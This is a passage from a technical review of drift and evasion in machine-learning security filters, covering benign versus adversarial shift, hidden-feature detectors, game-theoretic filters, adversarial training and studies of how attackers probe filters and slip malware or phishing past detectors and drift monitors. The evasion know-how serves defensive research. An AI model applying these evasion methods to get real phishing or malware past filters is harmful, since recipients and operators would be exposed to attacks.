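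That is a good result, but the researchers picked the detector's settings after seeing how well each one performed. They also compared it only with retraining on every batch. Retraining on every second or third batch would have saved about as much and might have been just as accurate.

Evidence from outside security is mixed on whether to retrain on a schedule or only when a detector signals drift. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) compared the two approaches for forecasting how much computing capacity a company will need. Waiting for a drift alarm halved the number of retrainings compared with a monthly schedule, but made forecasts more accurate for only half of the data series. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* found at least one detector for each of its three data sets that saved energy without reducing accuracy, but retraining with a badly chosen detector used more energy than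 retraining on a schedule.

For gradual drift, retraining on a schedule is the safer default, and alarms could trigger extra retrainings in between. Dasari proposes this combination but didn't test it. Missing values still need to be monitored. If a failed lookup records domain age as zero for two days of mail, the next scheduled retraining will weaken domain age as a warning sign, even after the lookup is working again.

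## Telling benign change from an attacker's change

A drift alarm shows that the mail has changed, but the operator still has to work out why. If a new customer caused the change, retraining will probably solve the problem permanently. If attackers rewrote their messages to get past the filter, they will probably rewrite them again after the filter is retrained on the new versions.

### A difference in cause

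An adversarial shift is a change that attackers make in response to the classifier. With a different classifier, it wouldn't have happened or would have taken another form. Every other shift is benign. The word describes only the cause, so a benign shift can still do harm. For example, when phishers switch to fake tax refunds in spring because people are expecting real ones, the shift is benign even if the filter misses more phishing as a result.

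Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*. They call drift "performative" when a deployed model's predictions cause it and "intrinsic" otherwise. Performative drift is broader than adversarial shift. For example, a shop that rewords its newsletter because the filter kept quarantining it is responding to the filter without attacking anyone.

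Either cause can produce any of the three statistical types of shift:

| | Benign | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | A recruitment agency joins, and more mail comes from strangers | Attackers switch from one file type that only attackers send to another that was rare in training |
| Label shift | Phishing triples during the tax season | Phishing triples because attackers notice that more of it is getting through |
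| Concept shift | A church receives genuine offers of money from strangers | Attackers move to hijacked old domains to look safe |

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) likewise describes both covariate and concept shifts that the model itself causes. Knowing the type of a shift therefore isn't enough to identify its cause. For example, the monitor in *What Changed?* (2026) measures how much the features and their relationship with the labels have each changed. This helps determine whether the model is now wrong, but not whether someone made it wrong on purpose.

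### Why the data alone cannot settle it

Suppose the share of phishing that comes from new domains falls from 40% to 10%, and the rest now comes from hijacked old domains. A company that sold cheap domains to criminals may have closed, or the criminals may have noticed that the filter treats new domains as suspicious. If the messages are the same in both cases, no statistic computed from them can distinguish the two causes, even with a correct label for every message.

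Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* that drifts with different causes can look alike in the features and labels yet need different responses. In their medical example, sicker patients are more likely to get a treatment and less likely to recover. If the disease becomes more severe, the recovery rate among treated patients may change even though the treatment works as well as before. If nobody recorded how severe each case was, nobody can tell from the records alone that the treatment still works as well. The filter's records likewise don't include an attacker's reason for changing a message.

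Michel and colleagues point out that a change can invalidate a classifier's decision boundary without altering the distribution of the data, so the change may not be visible in the inputs.

An operator can learn more by changing the classifier and watching whether anyone reacts. Gower-Winter and colleagues built a detector that labels items in a fixed pattern for a set period, ignoring the model's judgment, and then reverses the pattern. If items become more common whenever they get the label their senders want, the senders are responding. In tests on drinking water and loan data with artificial responses added, the detector caught nearly all of them except the weakest. Across all experiments, it raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs with no such response. The drift detector ADWIN could also detect the change when paired with a suitable classifier, but couldn't tell it from ordinary drift.

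This method would be hard to use in a phishing filter because it requires the operator to misclassify some items deliberately, which would mean delivering phishing messages. It also failed on a set of card payments of which only 0.172% were fraudulent.

A staged rollout is a less disruptive way to test whether attackers are reacting to a filter. If half the customers get a new version and phishing changes only in their mail, attackers are probably responding to the new version. If phishing changes for everyone, the cause is unclear, because attackers may test their messages on one customer and then send them to all.

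### Signs of a response to the classifier

*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) lists three characteristics of adversarial drift: only malicious items change, the change depends on the classifier in use, and it is meant to make that classifier fail.

The first mark, a change in only the malicious mail, is the easiest to check once labels arrive. It rules out many innocent explanations, such as a new customer or a new email program, because those change legitimate mail as well. But it is weak evidence on its own, since the spring tax lures also change only the malicious mail. In Android data, Alam and colleagues found that models were consistently less confident about malware than about legitimate apps, which they take as a sign that malware drifts more. Attackers avoiding detection could explain this, but so could criminals writing new programs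 for other reasons.

A better sign is a cluster of scores just below the threshold, because someone who edits a message until the filter passes it has little reason to keep editing. Suppose the example filter's threshold is 0.20, and on a normal day about 2,000 messages score between 0.18 and 0.20 and about 1,900 score between 0.20 and 0.22. The first count varies by about 45 by chance. If it rises to 2,600 while the second stays the same, something has pushed messages below the threshold.

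A marketing campaign can also produce a cluster just below the threshold if thousands of copies of one offer happen to score 0.19. The operator can check by moving the threshold to 0.17. If attackers created the cluster by testing their mail against the filter, it will tend to move below the new threshold, while the marketing campaign will stay at 0.19 and be quarantined. Trying this on a small share of the mail limits how many legitimate messages are quarantined. A shop that tests its newsletter against the filter would also adjust to the new threshold, so a cluster that moves shows that the sender is responding to the filter, but not necessarily that the sender is malicious.

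Attackers who test messages also leave near-copies behind. In Sethi and Kantardzic's simulations, attackers mixed their test items into the ordinary malicious traffic at a rate of 5%, and the classifier's accuracy barely fell. An operator who watches only the error rate would probably miss the testing. Near-copies are also common in legitimate mail. A shop may send 20 versions of an offer to find out which sells best, but it sends each version to thousands of subscribers. An attacker is more likely to send tests to a handful of mailboxes, and to send a new version soon after the filter blocks the last one.

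The timing of a shift helps identify an attack only if model releases are rare. Suppose half of all adversarial shifts begin within three days of a release. With a release every 90 days, about 3% of unrelated shifts would fall in that window by chance, so a shift there raises the odds of an attack about 15-fold. With weekly releases, 43% of unrelated shifts would fall in the window, and the timing barely changes the odds. A new model also changes the scores even when the data stay the same, so the operator should compare features instead of scores, or keep running the old model alongside the new one. Coincidences can mislead people during an incident, as when Cloudflare's staff mistook the effects of a faulty file for an attack.

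### Keeping some features hidden

Sethi and Kantardzic's main proposal was to make adversarial shift easier to recognize by hiding a second model from attackers. They rank the features by how informative they are and assign them alternately to two models. The first model makes all the decisions. The second classifies the same items, but its output doesn't affect what happens to them, so attackers can't learn about it by testing. If attackers learn to fool the first model, the two models start to disagree more often. When disagreement rises well above its normal level, the software requests labels to confirm the attack and then retrains both models.

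*A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) argues that a very restrictive classifier can be a mistake. It is harder to evade, but attackers who test it learn so much about legitimate items that a successful attack becomes difficult to find or to train against. Suppose there are two features, each equal to 1 for legitimate items and 0 for malicious ones. If the classifier uses both, attackers who keep testing it will learn to set both to 1, and their items become identical to legitimate ones. If it uses only the first, attackers can evade it with less effort, but testing reveals nothing about the second feature, so most of them will leave it at 0, which the defender can see.

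The two-model design was tested on streams of 20,000 items with a simulated attack in the second half. The table gives accuracy over each whole stream. The second column is for an earlier detector that monitors for a rise in borderline items, and the last is for an ideal system that receives the correct label for every item immediately.

| | Never retrained | Watching borderline items | Hidden features | Every label known |
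|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse movements (person or bot) | 74.3% | 73.9% | 96.5% | 97.7% |
| Phishing websites | 68.9% | 68.5% | 91.3% | 93.8% |
| Handwritten digits | 71.9% | 71.7% | 92.9% | 95.6% |
| Artificial data | 74.2% | 74.2% | 93.7% | 95.7% |

The design with hidden features came within three points of the ideal system while using labels for only 2.5% of the items. The detector that watched borderline items missed the attack on all four data sets, because the simulated attackers had discarded any item that looked borderline. Defenders therefore can't rely on the cluster of scores below the threshold to reveal an attack, since careful attackers will leave a wider margin and no cluster will form.

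Every shift in these tests was a simulated attack, and the legitimate items never changed, so the results don't show that hidden features can separate attacks from benign change. In real mail, a new customer could also make the models disagree. Counting the two kinds of disagreement separately would probably help, because evasion increases the number of messages that the first model passes and the second would flag, while a benign shift could increase either that number or the number that the first flags and the second would pass. The main tests also used streams that were half malicious. In a further test with 5% malicious items and only 25 labels available after the alarm, F1 was 0.84 when half the labels went to items on which the models disagreed (or fewer if there weren't enough such items), and 0.66 when the software chose all the items at random.

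Hiding features can lower accuracy, because the deciding model can't use them. On the phishing websites, a model with all the features was 96.3% accurate, and the weaker of two models with half the features each was 92.1% accurate. On a collection of spam with 499 features, the loss was only 0.3 points. A filter with four features could hardly spare any. The operator also can't act openly on what the hidden model detects, because if the system blocks a message as soon as that model flags it, attackers can start learning about that model too. Withdrawing such messages in batches some time after delivery would reveal less.

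### Five hard cases

The next table shows where each sign would appear in situations that an operator could easily misread. The entries are judgments, not measurements.

| | Only malicious mail changes | Scores cluster below the threshold | Near-copies | Hidden and visible features disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New customer | No | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
| Marketing campaign | No | Possible | Yes | Possible |
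| New version of an email program | No | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
| Legitimate users adopt AI writing tools | No | Unlikely | Possible | Likely if only the text is visible |
| Attack during an outage | Hard to tell | Scores unreliable | Possible | Only if both sets still work |

The table does not include the timing of a release because a release could coincide with any of the five cases. In the first three, the operator can usually find a better explanation outside the statistics. A new customer has a start date, and the change affects only that customer's mail. A marketing campaign has an identifiable sender. A new email program changes the headers on mail from many unrelated senders, including phishers who use it.

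Changes caused by AI writing tools are harder to classify, because they are gradual and affect both legitimate mail and phishing. Suppose the text model has learned that smooth, impersonal wording from a stranger is suspicious. As ordinary people start using the tools, it flags more legitimate mail. Attackers adopt the same tools, some to save time and some because the filter was catching their clumsy wording. Only the attackers who were being caught are responding to the filter, and their messages may look just like those of the others. The operator can still measure the benign change in mail between people who have written to each other for years, since very little of it is phishing. If their wording has changed as much as that of strangers, attackers are not the main cause.

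An attack during an outage is dangerous because the outage already explains the strange scores. When the domain lookup fails, for example, people attribute them to missing values and don't look for a second cause. But if attackers send more mail because the filter is weak, that part of the change is adversarial. The best check is to rescore the mail using only the features that still work, then compare the results with a normal day's mail scored on the same features. The missing features don't explain any remaining difference. Even with this check, a doubling of phishing is easy to miss because phishing is such a small share of all mail.

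### Combining the evidence

No single sign is conclusive, but Bayes' rule gives a way to add them up. Suppose 5% of drift alarms are adversarial, and a cluster of scores below the threshold appears in 60% of those and in 5% of the rest. Of 1,000 alarms, 50 are adversarial and 30 of them show the cluster. Of the other 950, about 47.5 show it. The probability that an alarm with a cluster is adversarial is therefore

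30 / (30 + 47.5) = 39%.

Finding a cluster raises the probability that an attacker caused the change almost eightfold, but a benign cause is still more likely. If there is no cluster, the probability falls only to about 2%.

Now suppose the operator also finds near-copies, which appear in 50% of adversarial cases and 10% of benign cases. If the two signs were independent, the probability of an attack would rise to 76%. But anyone who tests messages against the filter, including a marketer, tends to produce both signs. If, among cases with a cluster, near-copies appear in 80% of the adversarial ones and 50% of the benign ones, the probability rises only to 50%, and treating the signs as independent would make the operator far too confident.

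The inputs are also very uncertain. An operator with records of 100 past alarms would have about five adversarial ones to learn from. If three of those five showed a cluster, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%, so the probability that an alarm with a cluster is adversarial could be anywhere from 14% to 50%. If attackers learn to leave a wider margin, so that only 10% of adversarial cases show a cluster, that probability falls below 10%.

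### Attackers who avoid the drift detector

Attackers who know that an operator monitors drift have a reason to keep their changes inconspicuous. In *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, Acharya and Zhang (2026) tested how well an attacker could do this against a neural network trained on the BODMAS collection of Windows files (57,293 malicious and 77,142 harmless). Their simulated attacker had full access to the network and could alter feature values directly. They compared the scores of the altered malware with those of the original, using the population stability index (PSI) and other measures.

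| Changes to the malware | Passed as harmless | PSI |
|---|---|---|
| Very small | 3.1% | 0.0025 |
| Large | 72.0% | 0.51 |
| Large, with a penalty for differing from the original file | 52.7% | 0.38 |
| Twice as large, with a penalty for differing from the originals as a group | 94.9% | 0.33 |

All the effective attacks in the table exceed the usual PSI limit of 0.25 and would have raised an alarm. The one that stayed below it achieved very little, and even the 3.1% may be an overestimate, since the network would probably have missed some of this malware even if it had not been changed.

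The trade-off is less reassuring than it looks because it depends on a comparison that an operator can't make. Acharya and Zhang compared malware only with malware, but an operator sees malicious and benign inputs mixed together. If the share of phishing that got past the example filter rose from 10% to 72%, the number of flagged messages would fall from 18,900 to 12,700, but the PSI for flagged and unflagged mail would be only about 0.0025. The drop in the count would be obvious unless the attackers also sent more phishing. Evasion may also be harder for actual attackers than the study suggests, because nobody checked whether real, working files could have the altered feature values.

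Yang, Lie and Papernot tested a more realistic attacker against a classifier combined with a drift detector, either CADE or Transcendent. They used BODMAS and a set of Android apps. The attacker knew 10% of the training data, had no access to the defender's models, and could add to a file's features but not reduce them. In Windows files, the attacker could change only 17 of 2,381 features without breaking the program. Analysts examined the 500 files that the detector ranked as most unusual, so an attack succeeded only if the classifier labeled the malware benign and the detector did not rank it among those 500.

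Against the classifier alone, between 71% and 100% of the altered malware got through, and larger changes generally worked better. When the malware also had to evade CADE, larger changes could make the attack less successful, because they pushed files so far from the training data that CADE ranked them as unusual. Transcendent often gave less protection against large changes, because it judges files by their distance from a decision boundary, and a file far on the harmless side looks very typical of harmless files. Transcendent was weakest when it used the same kind of internal values as the classifier. This supports the reasoning behind hidden features, since a monitor that represents items in the same way as the classifier will tend to make the same mistakes.

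The defender in this study had far more help than an email operator could expect. The 500 files were 8% of the Windows files in the test month and 12% of the Android apps.

### Why the cause matters for the response

After a benign shift, the operator can label a sample of the new mail, retrain, and expect the improvement to last until something else changes, but after an adversarial shift, retraining prompts the attacker to adapt again. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) warns that when a model causes drift, each update is likely to cause more. The operator therefore has to do more than retrain, for example by limiting how often one sender can test the filter, searching delivered mail for earlier versions of the attack, and choosing features that are harder for the attacker to change.

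Defenders may also need to delay retraining. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) point out in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* that attackers can inject false data that imitates drift, either to trigger an unnecessary update or to slow down a necessary one. They found that existing drift detectors couldn't tell such data from real change.

Mistaking a benign shift for an attack also does harm. If the operator had treated the church's donation offers as a new scam and tightened the filter, the church would have lost even more of its mail.

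An operator rarely needs to be certain of an attack before acting. Suppose it takes ten hours to investigate an alarm as a possible attack, and an attack that nobody investigates does as much harm as losing 200 hours of work. If investigating would prevent that harm, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of an attack is above 5%. At 39%, it is clearly worthwhile. Blocking a whole group of senders does much more damage if the suspicion is wrong, so it should require much stronger evidence.

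### The case against separating them

Many malware researchers call every shift "concept drift" and don't try to separate the causes. Alam and colleagues propose a method that adapts to malware and legitimate apps at different rates, without identifying why either has changed.

The causes of a change may be even harder to separate than covariate, label and concept shift. In a new version of a malicious app, the developers may use new Android functions because the old ones have disappeared, copy code from another criminal group, and disguise the app's contents to get past antivirus products. They are responding to all of those products at once, so it may make no sense to ask what they would have done without one particular classifier. Benign and adversarial change also overlap in practice. Zha and colleagues exclude adversarial drift from the setting of their network intrusion detector, but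 they count attackers who imitate benign changes in traffic among its threats.

This is a good argument against sorting years of malware changes into benign ones and attackers' ones, and researchers can measure how fast detectors lose accuracy without doing so. It is less convincing for an operator dealing with one alarm, who only needs to know whether the attackers are likely to react to the next version of the filter, not all of their motives. An email operator also has better evidence than malware collections offer, because the operator knows when customers joined, when each model was deployed, and which senders kept trying after being blocked.

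## Making evasion harder for attackers who adapt

If a filter learns only from the last attack, attackers can always get past it by changing their methods. A defender can instead anticipate how attackers will respond and choose a classifier that takes more effort to evade than the attack is worth.

### Evasion as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between a defender, who picks a classifier, and an attacker, who knows which one was picked. The attacker looks for the changes that would get a message through with the least effort, and makes them only if a delivered message is worth more than that effort.

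The lopsided and even filters from the discussion of feature-dropout training both use four warning signs and a bias of −3.5, and both block any message that scores above zero. The lopsided filter gives the signs weights of 5, 1, 1 and 1, while the even filter gives each sign a weight of 2. Suppose that an attacker gains 10 by evading a filter and loses 4 for each sign removed.

| Signs removed, strongest first | Cost to attacker | Lopsided filter's score | Even filter's score |
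|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| One | 4 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Two | 8 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Three | 12 | −2.5 | −1.5 |

The attacker gains 6 by removing one sign to evade the lopsided filter. Evading the even filter is still possible, but the attacker would have to remove three signs and would lose 2, so a rational attacker wouldn't try.

This protection is fragile. If the cost of removing a sign falls from 4 to 3, three removals cost 9 and the attack is profitable again. Attackers also usually spread the cost of a redesign over many messages. An attacker who spends 12 on redesigning a message and then sends 100 copies spends 0.12 per copy. The filter deters that attacker only if the operator recognizes the copies quickly, so that very few get through after each redesign.

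Finding the set of changes that takes the least effort is NP-hard when the changes differ in effort and effect. This doesn't help the defender, because Dalvi and colleagues' approximate method needed only about half a second per email in the slowest case they tried.

### A filter that expects camouflage

Dalvi and colleagues also worked out the defender's reply. When a message x′ looks legitimate, their filter asks which spam messages the attacker would have turned into it, and adds up their probabilities:

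P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam),

where the sum runs over every message x that the attacker would send as x′. If many likely spam messages have x′ as their cheapest disguise, the filter blocks x′.

The test used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. A simulated spammer could make up to 20 changes per message, either adding words or replacing words with synonyms.

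| | Spam missed (of 481) | Legitimate messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, unaltered spam | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary filter, added words | 481 | 2 |
| Filter that expects camouflage, added words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary filter, synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Filter that expects camouflage, synonyms | 164 | 1 |

The filter recovered almost completely against added words, but the test conditions strongly favored it. It was given the spammer's exact penalty for each change and gain from each delivered message, while the spammer assumed that the old filter was still running. A spammer who added a few more words than necessary would probably have escaped, because the result would no longer be the lowest-penalty disguise for any spam message.

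The spammer and the filter kept adapting to each other and never reached a stable state. The spammer added words typical of legitimate mail, and the retrained filter stopped counting those words as evidence of legitimate mail. The spammer then dropped them, so the next filter counted them again. As a result, the filter's performance alternated between two levels.

### When the attacker moves second

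Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, built the order of play into the training. In a Stackelberg game, named after an economist, a leader commits to a move and a follower sees it before replying. Here the defender commits to weights w, and the attacker then changes each message x into x′. In simplified form, the defender solves

minimize over w: L_D(w, x′(w)) + penalty on large weights,

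where x′(w) is the message that minimizes L_A(w, x′) + ρ · ½‖x′ − x‖².

L_D is the defender's loss from wrong decisions and L_A is the attacker's loss from blocked messages. The last term penalizes the attacker for changing the original message, and ρ sets the strength of that penalty.

In the simplest version, where the attacker's loss rises in proportion to the score, the solution is a support vector machine with unequal safety margins. It has to put spam at least 1 + κ on the correct side of the threshold, but legitimate mail only 1 − κ, because spam is what the attacker will change. The value of κ grows as changes become easier to make.

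Brückner and Scheffer rejected a worst-case model as too pessimistic, because it assumes that the attacker wants to do the filter as much harm as possible, whereas a fraudster wants to make money. They also rejected a model in which both sides move at once, because it assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the filter, which is false if the attacker can test it.

They trained filters on small samples of the oldest mail in four collections and tested them on later mail. The best Stackelberg filter was significantly better than ordinary logistic regression in 57 comparisons and significantly worse in 5. It beat their worst-case version 48 times and lost 9 times. Against the model with simultaneous moves it won 16 times and lost 14, so the order of play made little difference in practice. Modeling an attacker also helped less as the amount of training mail grew. The spammers in these collections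 were not responding to the tested filters, so the results show how well the filters kept working on later mail, which is easier than withstanding an attacker who targets them.

Li and Vorobeychik (2018) point out that the method only works with features that can take any value, which rules out yes-or-no warning signs like the four in the example.

### Adding harmless-looking content

So far the attacker in the example has only removed warning signs. Suppose the even filter also subtracts 2.5 points for each of two signs of ordinary business mail, and the attacker can add either one at a cost of 1. Adding both lowers the score from 4.5 to −0.5 at a cost of 2, so the even weights on the warning signs give no protection against this attack.

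Malware detectors have the same problem. According to *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025), an attacker can alter almost any feature extracted without running a file, just by padding the file with useless material. The paper proves that monotonic detectors, in which adding something to a file can never lower the file's score, can resist such padding. For a linear filter, this means giving no negative weight to anything an attacker can add.

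However, the filter then can't use such content to clear legitimate mail. A real invoice with two of the four warning signs scores 0.5 and goes to quarantine. With negative weights, one sign of ordinary business mail would have lowered its score to −2. A sensible compromise is to keep negative weights only for evidence that is hard to fake, such as earlier replies from the recipient to the sender.

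### Changing a number and changing a working program

Anyone can change a domain's age from zero days to ten years in a table of features by typing a different number, but a real attacker has to get hold of a ten-year-old domain. That domain has its own reputation and sending history, so those features change too. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call such unplanned changes side-effect features. They may help the attacker or expose the attack.

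For software there is usually no way to work backwards from a desired set of feature values to a program that has them. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore define an attack by four constraints on the real object:

- The attacker must have a way to make the change.
- The program must still do what it did before.
- It must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The change must survive any cleaning that happens before classification.

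Several published attacks fail to meet one of these conditions. For example, one attack adds permissions that the app never uses, and a routine check can find and discard them.

The constraints make evasion harder but don't prevent it. Pierazzi and colleagues used a collection of 170,000 Android apps to automatically produce thousands of altered malicious apps that met the constraints, taking a few minutes per app on average. These apps evaded both the Drebin detector and SecSVM, a version of Drebin with limits on its weights. SecSVM did better in earlier tests because they counted how many features an attacker changed, but a real modification can change many features at once.

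A phishing page has to fool people as well as the classifier. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, showed 470 people screenshots of login pages and other web pages. Of the four kinds of alteration that got pages past a detector, three left them about as convincing as ordinary phishing pages, but people noticed the fourth, added typing errors. They also found it easier to spot real attackers' phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector than ordinary phishing pages. The participants knew they were looking for phishing, so they probably did better than they would at work. Still, evasion seems to make some real attackers' pages less convincing, which lowers the 10 in the example as well as adding to the cost.

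### What real attackers do

Much research on evasion assumes that attackers compute gradients, which show how a small change in each feature would affect the classifier's score. Computing them requires a copy of the classifier or a good imitation. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that actual attackers use much simpler tactics, and that security companies have therefore not prioritized defenses against sophisticated ones.

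Researchers searched a public database of AI incidents and found no case that involved gradients. They also examined a security company's phishing website detector, which had given uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. A small sample of the rest used decades-old tricks. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a review of documented evasion cases, lists blurring, cropping and misspelling as examples from that detector.

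This is good evidence that simple tricks are common, but weaker evidence that sophisticated attacks are rare. The pages came from the detector's uncertain cases, so a page altered well enough to look clearly legitimate would not have been among them. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that they can't prove no attacker uses gradients.

Attackers' skill and time also matter more than most experiments allow for. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few attempts as possible, the winning team needed 320 attempts and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing, but the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last. An attacker short of time would prefer the third-placed team's result. Apruzzese and colleagues found that only three of 88 papers on attacks and defenses of this kind gave any cost in money,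 and none counted human effort.

### Cheaper variation with language models

In a comment reproduced by Apruzzese and colleagues, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that calculating an evasive example takes an attacker little effort. Building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious feature in common takes much more, he said. Language models should make such tools easier to build.

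Reports from 2026 suggest that attackers use AI widely. Palmer (2026), in *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*, reports that attacks using AI nearly doubled in a year. The security company Kaspersky has found language models writing substantial portions of malicious software, according to Gadget's *AI advances malware threat* (2026). Muncaster (2026), in *AI Is Making Attacks Cheaper, Faster and More Covert, Says ReliaQuest*, describes a study that concluded AI makes attacks cheaper, faster and harder to detect.

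More attacks don't necessarily mean more successful ones. Palo Alto Networks' research unit analyzed 405 malware samples linked to AI and found that only 12 had reached computers in real use (Kovacs, 2026, *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*). Studies released around the Black Hat security conference in August also found greater speed and scale but familiar methods (THE Journal, 2026, *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks*). In December, Proofpoint, which sells mail filters, described the reality for email as "much sloppier" than the warnings about skilled AI-assisted deception (Proofpoint, 2026, *2026*).

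These findings are compatible, because a tool can lower the cost of each attempt while most attempts stay poor. The samples also overrepresent careless attackers, because analysts can link malware to AI only if the malware carries some trace of AI use. The lower cost matters to defenders even if the quality never improves. In the example, lowering the cost per change from 4 to 3 was enough to make the even filter worth evading.

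### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds altered malicious items, with their correct labels, to the training data. In its general form the defender solves

min over φ of E[ max over x′ in Δ(x) of L(f_φ(x′), y) ].

Here f_φ is the classifier with settings φ, y is the correct label, L is the loss, and E is the average over the training items. Δ(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the defender expects. The inner part finds the version with the highest loss, and the outer part adjusts φ to reduce that loss. Legitimate items stay unaltered.

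In the example, an attacker who will spend at most 10 can remove two signs, so Δ(x) contains every version of the message with up to two signs missing. The calculation is the same as in training against an opponent who deletes features, and it also favors evenly spread weights. But Δ(x) can also include versions with features added or replaced.

Because nobody can search every altered version of a real program, engineers run a simulated attack on the current classifier, add the altered items to the training data, retrain, and repeat. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden and colleagues did this for 15 rounds with seven Android malware detectors. They used two simulated attackers, one that learned by trial and error which modifications tend to work and one that greedily picked whichever modification seemed best at each step. Both had full access to the detectors, including their scores. The table gives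 the average share of malware that got past the detectors afterwards.

| | Tested against the learning attacker | Tested against the greedy attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against the learning attacker | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| Trained against the greedy attacker | 62.4% | 35.6% |

The 9.9% figure is a big improvement, since in a related test the learning attacker succeeded nearly every time against a detector with no hardening. Training against the greedy attacker was much less effective, even against the greedy attacker itself. McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of modifications the detectors were trained on. The greedy attacker kept choosing from a small group, while the learning attacker tried many different ones on its way to a good strategy.

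Training against the learning attacker lowered the detectors' average F1 on unaltered apps in the first test month from 80.4% to 74.8%. The loss varied a lot between detectors. SecSVM's F1 fell from 78.7% to 60.8%, which few operators would accept, while the random forest's fell only from 83.3% to 81.8%. The hardened random forest let through less than 4% of either attacker's malware. HCC, a neural network, also kept nearly all its F1 but still let through 51% of the greedy attacker's malware. Over three years without retraining, the hardened detectors averaged an F1 of 29.5%, compared with 26.7% for the originals, though both figures are too low to be useful.

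The success rates count only malware that every detector caught in its original form, so they leave out malware the detectors would have missed anyway. If a hardened detector catches 70% of unaltered malware and 9.9% of that gets through once altered, the detector catches about 63% of the altered malware.

### Modifications outside the training

A defender can train only on modifications that somebody has thought of. To see how much this matters, McFadden and colleagues repeated the hardening with only half of the available modifications. The attacker succeeded 8.7% of the time when limited to that same half, and 91.3% of the time when allowed to use all of the modifications.

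This result suggests that the detectors had mostly learned to discount particular additions instead of recognizing what makes an app malicious. Real attackers aren't confined to the defender's list, so an operator should treat figures like 9.9% as valid only for known modifications. However, this attacker could see the detector's scores and test it without limit, which few real attackers can do, so 91.3% is closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

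Training a detector to resist edited feature values can also fail to protect it against modified programs. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) hardened a detector that adjusts to newer malware using few labels. Adversarial training reduced attack success to as little as 3.2% when the attacker edited feature values and 5.1% when the attacker modified working programs, but training for either kind of attack gave no protection against the other. Altered examples of older malware were essential for resisting edited feature values but weakened the defense against modified programs. Edited feature values are easier to generate, but a team that hardens its detector with them may be preparing for an attack that nobody can carry out.

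### Limiting what attackers can learn

According to *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, documented evasions tend to start when the attacker finds a source of feedback that allows unlimited tests. Defenders could therefore limit the number of tests, but the limit would have to be very low. In *REPLICANT*'s main experiment, the attacker had no access to the detector and learned only whether it had blocked each attempt. After practicing on its own detector, the attacker got 78.8% of malware past the real one within 20 attempts, using 7.4 on average. Choosing modifications at random still worked for 59.4%.

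Even a limit of one attempt would not have been enough. When the attacker prepared malware entirely on its own detector and submitted it without feedback, 43.3% got through. Commercial services may be harder to attack. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found that attacks on image recognition services fell short of published claims of over 95% success in fewer than 1,000 attempts. But a mail filter is easy to test, since anyone can open a mailbox with the same provider and see what arrives. Attackers can also spread their tests over many accounts, so a limit per sender does little by itself.

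Delaying feedback may work better than counting attempts. If an attacker learns the outcome only once a day, for instance because the provider removes bad messages in daily batches, seven attempts take a week. Some defenses instead analyze the sequence of tests. *EGAMA-RC* (2026) describes one called MalProtect, which combines several signs of systematic testing rather than relying only on similar or unusual items. This should make it harder to evade by varying the tests.

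Hiding scores has almost no downside, since most senders don't need to see them. It hinders attackers who use scores to tell whether a change helped, but it doesn't stop those who can manage with a yes or a no, as the 78.8% success rate shows. Keeping the detector's design secret helps somewhat more. When the attacker's practice detector had the same design and features as the target, 96.6% of the malware got through, after an average of 3.6 attempts. When the two differed in design, features and training year, 73.0% got through, after an average of 8.5 attempts.

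According to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), network intrusion detectors give outsiders no feedback, and the most practical attack on them is to make simple changes blindly. Secrecy can't prevent these changes because attackers don't need feedback to make them.

Randomization makes an attacker's test results unreliable. *EGAMA-RC* gives the example of StratDef, which keeps changing the models it uses. Suppose a filter picks one of two models at random for each message, and an attacker has a message that passes only one of them. The message will pass a single test half the time, and it will pass five in a row one time in 32. To be fairly sure that a message passes both models, the attacker therefore needs about five times as many tests. But the attacker can also skip the tests, send the message and reach half the recipients. If the operator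 has the resources to run both models on every message and blocks whatever either one flags, no copies would get through, but there would be more false alarms.

Defenses that work by confusing the attacker have often failed under close study. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defenses accepted at a leading machine learning conference. Seven failed against attacks adapted to them, because they had made gradients hard to use without making the classifier much harder to fool. Testing a defense only against standard attacks therefore doesn't show whether it can withstand an attacker who adapts.

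### Layers that use different data

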